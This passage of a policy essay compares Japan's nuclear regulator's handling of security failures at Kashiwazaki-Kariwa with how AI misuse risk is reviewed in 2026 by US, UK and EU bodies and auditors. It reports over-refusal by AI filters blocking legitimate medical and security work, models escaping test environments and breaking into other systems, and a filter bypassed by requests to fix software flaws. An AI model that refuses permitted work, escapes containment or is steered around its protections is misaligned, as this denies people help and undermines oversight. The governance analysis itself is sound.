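Local politicians suspected that officials had kept quiet to get the safety programme approved. Fuketa did not think so. He said the security division had at first judged the incident to be minor, and he had never asked its staff to report small cases. He accepted that the commissioners shared the blame for this. Nobody outside the division checked its judgement until shortly before he heard about the case in January.

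Fuketa also said that the division's staff worked in a closed room because of the information they handled, and found it hard to talk to other departments. A second check on their judgements would have required another group working under similar restrictions. He added that regulators learn slowly in this field because other countries explain in general how they rate security failures but do not share particular cases.

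Secrecy explains some of the delay but did not make it necessary. The commissioners had discussed the Mihama security plan in August 2020, so the secretariat already had a way to bring them sensitive matters. The NRA also had ways to share information between departments. Its rules required an inspector who noticed a problem in another field to tell the section responsible, and it was vetting safety reviewers so that they could read secret security documents. But in the ID card case, the staff failed to pass the information up to the people in charge.

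### Should the card have affected the safety decision?

The commissioners discussed whether they would have treated TEPCO's safety programme differently if they had known. Most thought not, because using a colleague's card broke the plant's security rules and the safety programme dealt with other matters. Fuketa thought using the programme against TEPCO would be an abuse of power, like arresting someone on an unrelated charge. He conceded that a much more serious security failure might be different.

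At least one commissioner disagreed. The review had been a chance to question TEPCO's attitude, and this commissioner thought such confusion over entry to the plant would probably have affected the decision.

The minority had the better argument about the evidence. TEPCO's promises gave little assurance if its staff hid mistakes and overrode alarms, and the person who hid the lost card worked in the control room. Fuketa had a fair point about the law, since a regulator should not refuse one approval merely to punish a breach of different rules. But the commissioners could have followed up on the incident without refusing approval. They had more than five weeks between the report and the formal approval to ask TEPCO whether staff treated safety alarms the same way.

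A single regulator should be well placed to ask this kind of question. The NRA had both pieces of information, but the officials who knew about the card were not the ones deciding whether to trust TEPCO's promises.

### The broken intrusion detectors

A more serious case emerged on 27 January 2021, the day after the commissioners heard about the card, when TEPCO reported that some of the plant's security equipment had failed. The secretariat asked about the rest of the equipment, and on 15 February TEPCO admitted to more failures.

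From March 2020, the plant might not have detected an intruder at several places, and at more than one of them the weakness had lasted for over 30 days. TEPCO's own guards knew that its substitute measures did not work. Similar failures went back to January 2018. The NRA found no sign that anyone had broken in. In a February 2024 summary, its secretariat said the outage had lasted about 11 months and blamed it partly on a belief at TEPCO that the company had no bad people.

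The NRA rates security findings green, white, yellow or red, with red the worst. It had rated the misuse of the card white, but in March it rated the detector failures red. Fuketa had said in February that such a result might affect the safety programme. The NRA put on hold the approval needed to load fuel into reactor 7, and in April it ordered TEPCO not to move nuclear fuel at the plant until security had improved.

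That order shows an advantage of having one regulator. Reactor 7 had already passed its main safety reviews, but TEPCO could not start it without moving fuel. Because the NRA regulated both safety and security under the same law, it could keep the reactor from starting over a security failure without persuading another agency. A separate security regulator could do the same only if the law gave it power over fuel.

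The order lasted about two years and eight months, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. In December 2023 the NRA lifted it and reconfirmed that TEPCO was fit to run the plant. The regulator had therefore begun to treat security as relevant to the company's general fitness, though most of its commissioners had earlier seen the ID card as a separate matter.

### What the foreign advisers said about secrecy

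In August 2021 the NRA asked three foreign advisers for comments: Jamet, the former NRC chairman Richard Meserve, and Andy Hall, a former head of nuclear inspection in Britain. All three thought that an organisation's leaders must know about its security problems.

Hall gave the most specific advice. He would limit security information to a small number of staff with the right clearance, including everyone in the chain of command up to the most senior managers. He also suggested that the NRA keep a list of risks to its own work, which could include the risk that secrecy would stop its leaders from supervising properly. His advice would have dealt with the delay over the ID card. It would do less to help safety and security staff find conflicts, because a fire engineer outside that chain of command would still not see the security plan.

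Meserve, who led the NRC during the attacks of September 2001, rejected the idea that security is too specialised for a regulator's leaders. He had come to the subject with little experience and found it "usually easier to master" than the harder technical problems in safety. He recommended the NRC's practice of announcing that inspectors have found a security problem at a plant, and that the plant has dealt with it, without giving details that would help an attacker. The NRA had been publishing only the dates of security findings in its quarterly reports, a practice Fuketa had already called a mistake.

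Meserve thought the commissioners had been suitably involved in the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa cases. Fuketa was more critical of his own organisation. He called the special treatment of security a "far-reaching cause" of what had happened, and wrote that some people wanted such treatment because it reduced their accountability or hid their incompetence. His account is more convincing than Meserve's because the secretariat had admitted telling the commissioners too late.

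### Would two regulators have done better?

The head of a separate security regulator would probably have heard about the ID card within days, because it would have been one of the agency's main cases. The agency might also have noticed the broken detectors sooner, but it would have relied on the same reports and inspections, and TEPCO did not report the detectors for months.

A separate safety regulator, however, might never have heard about the card. It would have approved TEPCO's safety programme in October as the NRA did, and the security agency would have needed a reason and permission to tell it. In that respect the merged regulator failed in much the same way as two separate ones could have, but its failure was easier to correct. In February 2021 the NRA decided that staff must promptly tell the chairman and commissioners about any case that might count as an inspection finding, even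 at the lowest level, and any case they were unsure of. When TEPCO reported the further detector failures on 15 February, the commissioners knew within two days.

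## Who reviews AI misuse risk today

When the intrusion detectors failed at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan's nuclear regulator could examine the secret details and forbid TEPCO to move fuel. As of December 2026, no reviewer of AI models has both full access to the evidence and the legal power to refuse a release. Government testers in the US and Britain test models before release but cannot block them. EU officials can take a model off the market, but they do not approve models before release.

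Reviewing a misuse argument involves three separate jobs: testing the model, advising on the results, and deciding whether the company may release it. The table shows who does each one.

| Reviewer | Job | What it can see | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | Tests and advises | Models that developers choose to share | None |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Sets a classified benchmark and advises | Models that developers choose to share, and intelligence | None under the 2026 executive order, but reportedly some in practice |
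| UK AI Security Institute | Tests and advises | Models that developers choose to share | None |
| EU AI Office | Reads reports and can investigate | Reports with few or no redactions | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| METR and other outside evaluators | Assess and advise | Whatever the company agrees to show | None |
| Auditors promised under the September 2026 accord | Will check companies' controls | Not yet settled | None |

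### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The main American tester is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI.

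In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with misuse protections reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. They are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a company can release its model even if it dislikes the results.

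Few people at NIST are experts on nerve agents or nuclear weapons, so the centre draws on other agencies through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's chief AI office
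- the Department of Energy, along with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. Their work covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, among others, and includes joint risk assessments and mock attacks. The taskforce lets the centre consult intelligence agencies, roughly as the NRC does when it sets the design basis threat for nuclear plants. But unlike the NRC, the centre cannot turn their advice into binding rules.

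### What a test can show about a misuse argument

A misuse argument has several steps, and a test before release can check only some of them.

| Step in the argument | Evidence needed | Can a test before release check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Without protections, how much dangerous help could the model give? | Tests with the protections off | Yes |
| The protections stop people from getting that help | Attempts to get past them | Partly, because testers may miss a method |
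| Staff notice the people who get past | Records of real customers' accounts | Only in a simulation |
| Few people will try | Intelligence about possible attackers | No |
| Nobody will steal the model and remove its protections | A review of the company's own security | No |

Testing a model with its protections removed is most useful when the model does badly. If it cannot help a novice make a pathogen even without them, the company hardly needs the other steps. But if the model does well, the company learns only that the protections matter, and someone still has to examine them.

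Suppose testers then turn the protections on and need an average of 100 hours to get past them. If 50 people a year each try for 20 hours, they spend 1,000 hours in total, and roughly 10 of them get through. If the company's monitoring team closes nine in ten of those people's accounts in time, about one person a year gets dangerous help.

But if the first person to succeed posts the method online, the other 49 no longer have to search for one. All 50 could get through, and about five would get dangerous help before losing access. As with the two emergency pumps, the calculation went wrong because it treated the attempts as independent. The testers' figure of 100 hours is still correct, but the risk now depends mostly on how quickly the company learns of the method and blocks it.

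Testing a model's ability to attack can also cause an accident. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had got out of test environments, and some of the models broke into other organisations' systems. A reviewer who asks for a model without its protections to study misuse therefore also has to think about how to contain it. An American nuclear plant would have to look for this kind of conflict between safety and security before changing its security arrangements.

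### A classified benchmark that covers only hacking

In June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also gave the NSA a formal role. Its director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

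Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to fix their systems. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its section on new models does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be a covered model. The centre and the TRAINS Taskforce could still test it for biological risks if its developer agreed.

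The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials planned to discuss it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 4 August. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were complaining that the government's safety reviews were inconsistent, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

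Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to fail on purpose, and an attacker could learn which skills the government fears most. The case for also keeping the procedure secret seems weaker, since publishing the framework's timetable or the process for challenging a result would not help anyone hack a power grid. The NRC keeps secret the number of attackers that nuclear plants must prepare for, but it publishes the types of weapons and tactics and invited public comment on them.

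In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres with cleared staff to assess the standards. The NRC also writes the design basis threat and judges plants against it, but operators must know the details to comply, and a hearing board sometimes examines the result.

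### Does the government already refuse models?

The NSA may have more influence than its formal role gives it. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

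He did not name the models or explain what rejection meant, and the executive order gives the government no power to reject a model. But companies may comply without a legal order, because they want to sell to the government and may fear stricter laws if they ignore an NSA warning and something goes wrong.

If the report is right, the public cannot tell which models officials stopped or whether they applied the same test to each company. A company would also find it hard to appeal, because there may be no written decision. The Catawba intervenors lost most of their disputes over access, but the NRC had to publish its reasons, which readers can still judge 20 years later.

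### The centre moves closer to the White House

In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

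In November, two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, saying the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, republished by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also described a weak organisation. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was running both NIST and the centre. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

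Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but softened findings are harder to detect now that the centre no longer publishes its results. Outside experts could previously notice if a conclusion did not follow from the tests. Now the company involved, the centre and the White House may be the only ones who know what a test found.

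The centre's position was awkward even before the move, because the IAEA wants nuclear regulators to be independent of any part of government that promotes the industry, and the Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business. Political pressure could affect which risks the centre's staff test for and what they tell the rest of the government, though it cannot make the centre approve a model, since the centre has no power to refuse one.

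### Will the promised auditors hold clearances?

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed through Elon Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

1. controls on each model during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks
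2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
4. a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired before there are any standards to check. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

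Neither the accord, as Mascellino describes it, nor the later list of deadlines mentions security clearances. An auditor would not need one for much of the work. The company owns its monitoring rules, its records of which attacks got past a model's protections, and its files on accounts it has closed, and it can show them to anyone who signs a confidentiality agreement. A good auditor could use these to check the second and third steps of the misuse argument more fully than a test before release can.

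Without a clearance, however, the auditor could not see the NSA's benchmark, the results of classified tests or intelligence about who might attack. If a classified test found that a model could help someone disable a particular kind of water pump, an auditor who did not know this might spend a month confirming that the protections against phishing emails worked and never check the protections against an attack on the pump.

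A company cannot grant its auditor a security clearance. In the United States, a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor one, and the background check can take months. Large accounting and consulting firms may already employ cleared staff because of their government work, but even they would have to show a need to know, which the cleared opponents in the Catawba case failed to do.

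The other difficulty is that the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor. An auditor who finds a serious weakness reports it to a committee of the company's board. The published terms do not require anyone to tell the government, and the auditor cannot stop a release.

### Britain's institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. Much of this work is security in the sense used here, but the institute's staff still study accidental harms, including people losing control of an AI system. Having one body handle both should make it easier to notice when a test for one kind of harm creates a danger of the other.

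In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that its experts had found a way past the protections of every system they had tested. For some kinds of harmful request, though, getting past one model's protections took about 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of another model released six months earlier. This difference is useful evidence for an argument about misuse, because someone is easier to catch if they have to work for a day rather than ten minutes.

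The institute is part of the government's technology department and is not a regulator. It cannot make a company hand over a model or stop the company from releasing one that institute staff consider dangerous. Its influence comes from the quality of its work and from companies wanting to keep working with it. It may therefore be reluctant to publish a harsh finding about a company that could refuse to share its next model.

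### Who receives full reports in the European Union

The European Union comes closest to combining access with power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including misuse. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Most large developers signed its chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused.

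Under the code, a company sends a report on each such model to the AI Office, part of the Commission, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, so it contains something close to a full misuse argument. The AI Office receives it unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies may cut details that would weaken their protections or reveal commercial secrets.

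The exception for national security could matter a great deal if American officials test a model in a classified setting, because the company may be unable to tell the AI Office what they found. European officials would then have the company's argument without what may be the best evidence against it. Japan's NISA had the reverse problem, since it knew the secret but could not tell the companies.

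The Act lets the Commission demand further information and run its own evaluations. It can also fine a developer or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply from August 2026. They work well for a model that people use through the developer's own website, because the developer can switch it off, but badly for one that anyone can download, because copies remain on people's computers after a recall. A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the first customers may get dangerous help while officials are still reading the report.

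### What METR saw and what readers could see

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to its internal data. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

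Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

METR's staff could base their estimate on evidence they had seen, but readers had to trust METR's judgement, much as they had to trust the NRC when it rejected the Catawba board's conditions. An outside review of a misuse argument would meet the same difficulty, though METR's subject here was not misuse. They were still better off than if Anthropic had assessed itself, because METR also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which readers could not have known from the report alone.

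Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival could copy a method that had doubled the rate of progress. But Anthropic decided both what METR could see and what it could publish, and had a commercial interest in both decisions. In an argument about misuse risk, Anthropic could also justify redactions by saying the details would help attackers, and outsiders would find it even harder to tell whether a redaction was necessary or merely served the company's interests.

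### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A second case concerned a capability that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that researchers had found with one of its models. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

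Anthropic and OpenAI later made more serious findings. While each was testing unreleased models, its researchers discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The companies told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", according to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they were strengthening their models' protections so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks.

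The public learned of the findings three days earlier, when the NSA called them a significant threat and urged operators of sensitive government systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. On the same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not at first reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

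The two statements may be compatible. The NSA also warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted messages to read later, which threatens anything that has to stay secret for years, even if nobody can break the encryption today. But outsiders could not check this, because neither company has named the affected methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed but could not share the details. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advised people to assume that two widely used types of encryption, RSA and elliptic curve, were affected.

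It is also unclear whether the government tried to stop the research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause it and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had agreed, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In their statement, the companies do not mention a pause, but they cite a cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

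The government handled one part of this better than the NRC and NISA handled the B.5.b measures. It told everyone who runs a computer system what to do without revealing the weakness that made it necessary. This was possible because operators don't need to understand the weakness to fix it; a bank, for example, can replace its encryption without knowing how the old kind fails.

The companies' new protections are harder to check. To test whether a model would help someone attack RSA, a reviewer needs to know what a useful hint looks like, and that depends on the restricted findings. The NSA and a few people at each company could do this test. The centre's ordinary testers, a British evaluator or an auditor hired in December probably could not. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might sometimes prefer a weakness to stay secret. In this case it issued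 a public warning, which is some evidence that it put protection first.

### Bills that would give reviewers more power

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

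Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to nuclear licensing, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators might be able to watch the monitoring team and see how it treats real accounts, which they could not learn from a test before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have less basis for judging a company's argument.

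Anthropic circulated a weaker draft of its own, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court would give the company a fair hearing, but the standard is hard to meet for misuse, because officials might be able to show that a model would teach someone to make a pathogen but not that anybody was about to try.

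A regulator in the Commerce Department would also depend on the NSA for some of its evidence. Unless its staff had clearances and access to the classified benchmark, they could approve a model without knowing that another agency had found it capable of attacking a water supply.

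## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

An AI regulator that could not see the NSA's findings would be in a similar position to the Japanese power companies before Fukushima, which never heard about the American measures for coping without power. The prediction that this would cause trouble rests on an analogy with four steps:

1. People who misuse an AI model, like saboteurs, look for the weakest point in its defences.
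2. Reviewers need restricted information to judge those defences.
3. In nuclear power and aviation, dividing the review of safety and security led to interface problems.
4. Dividing the review of AI will therefore lead to interface problems too.

The first two steps largely hold. The third holds only in a weaker form, and the word "will" in the fourth claims too much.

### Testing the four steps

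Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that people attacking an AI system, like saboteurs at a pump, can deliberately cause a failure that would rarely happen by chance. In June 2026, for example, someone reportedly got past the anti-hacking filters on Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 by asking it to fix the flaws in a particular piece of software (SoftwareSeni company blog, *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*). A request to repair code looks innocent, but the repairs show where the flaws are.

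The second step is true of only some evidence. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a company can argue that misuse risk is low either because the model lacks the ability to help or because the company's protections keep people from using that ability. Only the second argument needs details that would help an attacker, and the company can show most of those to a reviewer in confidence. Secrecy should therefore obstruct an AI review less than it obstructed the Catawba hearing, except where the evidence is classified.

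The third step attributes too much to divided review. The laptop ban and the El Paso laser fit that explanation well, but Japan's single regulator also failed to tell its own leaders about the borrowed ID card, and the conflict over cockpit doors would exist under any arrangement. These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often divided review works.

Reviewers who never check a protective measure for side effects will probably miss some of the harm it causes, whether safety and security have one regulator or two. This conclusion is weaker but easier to defend.

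*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and changes faster. Hatz replies that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings without close similarity, and that we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail in AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not justify predicting that AI will have the same problems unless AI shares the features of nuclear power that caused them.

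### Five differences

**The attacker may be an ordinary customer.** In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped someone develop biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The company could not tell whether the research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026). A nuclear plant can keep people away from equipment they have no work to do on, but an AI company sells to strangers, many of whom have good reasons to ask about viruses.

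Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. Almost everyone the filter stops would be innocent, which weakens the comparison with fences and guards but strengthens the worry about side effects.

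**The harm happens far from the developer.** Guards and operators at a nuclear plant use the same corridors, so their needs conflict. An AI developer never sees the laboratory where a customer might grow a pathogen. Such conflicts are therefore less likely in AI, which weakens the analogy. Gaps between organisations may matter more. Gounder points to weaknesses in both DNA order screening and the rules for AI. One possible gap, though this is conjecture, is that an AI reviewer assumes DNA suppliers will catch a dangerous order, while the suppliers assume AI models will refuse to help design one.

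**People can copy a working attack on an AI model with almost no effort.** A method for getting past the model's filters can spread online in hours. A saboteur who finds a way into one nuclear plant still has to get people and weapons there, and other plants have different layouts. The comparison with sabotage therefore understates the risk of AI misuse.

**Models and protections change within weeks.** Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July with new protections. It announced a rewritten biology filter on 7 August and released Fable 5.1, with different hacking filters, at the start of September. The NRC's clearance process for Safeguards Information (SGI) can take 190 days, so a reviewer who started it on the day Fable 5 came out could have waited until mid-December. The NRC's procedures are therefore a poor model for AI. Frequent changes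 also make interface problems more likely, since each change is another chance to overlook a side effect.

**No state appears to have published an AI equivalent of the design basis threat.** The NRC tells every American nuclear plant what kind of attacker to prepare for, while AI companies choose their own. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined developer that prepares for a novice with less than $30,000. Anthropic also worries about state weapons programmes, and cites a public American intelligence assessment that concludes several probably exist. Two companies could therefore both report a low risk but assume different attackers. The NSA's classified benchmark does not settle this, because it measures what a model can do, not who might use it. Governments could remove this difference by writing a standard that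 defines the attacker. Until they do, separate reviewers may disagree simply because they assume different attackers.

### Filters that blocked medical and security work

The best-documented side effects of AI misuse protections come from filters. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It chose a broad filter because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and because developing a precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

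*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes user reports that the filter reacted to harmless requests and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. People could now get help with laboratory results and symptoms, and doctors could get help with more of their clinical work. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

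The documented harm is that users lost help. A doctor might also have made a mistake because the weaker model gave a worse answer, but that is conjecture.

Security specialists have a similar problem, because they have to discuss attacks in order to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to AI models while defending computer networks in an American competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack, which is among the most useful things a defender can do.

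The models refused students more often when they said they had permission, rejecting 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. The two groups of requests might have differed in other ways, so the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the mention of permission. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

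The models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current ones. But the problem persisted in 2026. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that a software company's founder said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let people search for software flaws but not write programs that exploit them. It expected the hacking filters to intervene about 60% less often per session for users of its coding tool.

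Anthropic also offers a version with looser protections, called Mythos, to people it has vetted. Vetting solves the problem that Campbell and colleagues found, because Anthropic checks a claim of permission once and the model no longer has to infer whether it is true. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company developed the biology programme with the US government. But only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at launch, so a hospital security team in Kenya still had to use the filtered version.

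Anthropic weighed both sides itself, so divided review did not cause these problems. It narrowed the biology filter within two months because it both heard the complaints and controlled the filter. An outside reviewer responsible only for misuse would have had less reason to ask for a narrower filter.

### Monitoring and customers' privacy

An attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. To detect this kind of misuse, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when it released Fable 5. Many customers in regulated industries found the change hard to accept. Some handle confidential legal documents or drug safety reports, and the law limits who may read them.

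*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic worked out with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the records for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

The announcement came in September, before the system was ready. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any data retention. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily gave up a form of detection it had called necessary. The risk may have been small, since someone at a large bank is unlikely to be making a pathogen, but the company has published no estimate.

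The finished system may also be weak when a research firm's own managers are doing something dangerous, because the warning would go to that firm. It is not known whether this has happened. A privacy regulator might welcome sending the warning to the firm, while a misuse reviewer might object, so somebody has to consider both views.

Privacy is not safety in the sense used here. But Anthropic justifies the monitoring as protection against both misuse and models misbehaving on their own, so a company that stops keeping records loses some protection against accidents as well as attackers.

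### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those in the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department has no general power to block a model's release, but this export order had much the same effect as a recall.

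SoftwareSeni says the reported trick of asking for repairs prompted the order. The shutdown also ended access to Mythos 5 for every member of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access 11 days after getting it.

Two days after the order, security executives and researchers asked the department to reverse it and set up a transparent technical review, according to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then the government's testing centre had validated new protections, according to noze's *Fable 5 redeployed*.

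The order may not have kept the technique from attackers. According to Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, gave the same result. Shutting down a reactor removes most of the danger at that site, but shutting off one AI model does little if another can do the same job. But Anthropic had an interest in this finding, and officials may have feared that the technique would lead to something worse in a model as strong as Fable 5.

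The order and the work it interrupted were both meant to stop attackers, so two security measures conflicted, as they did when soldiers destroyed a border agency's drone. The order also resembles the laptop ban, because the government acted quickly on a threat and the people affected pointed out the side effects afterwards.

The cryptography findings of December 2026 are an example of blocked information, since people who maintain encryption software may need the details that Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld. But there is no documented case of a defender failing because those details were withheld.

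### One change that affects both accidents and attacks

Most of the side effects above concern privacy, medical help or defence against hackers. Conflicts between safety and security in the strict sense are harder to find. The clearest examples are the accidents that security tests caused in 2026, when models escaped from their test environments.

Training can also create a conflict between security and safety. In adversarial training, engineers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. Qi and colleagues cite research showing that this makes a model harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs. A system for reading X-rays might become better at resisting tampering but worse at spotting common fractures. A security reviewer would then conclude that the system had improved, while a safety reviewer would conclude that it had got worse.

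Much of that research used image classifiers. Hardening a current language model against misuse may have led to an accident in the same way, but this is conjecture.

### What researchers say about joining the two fields

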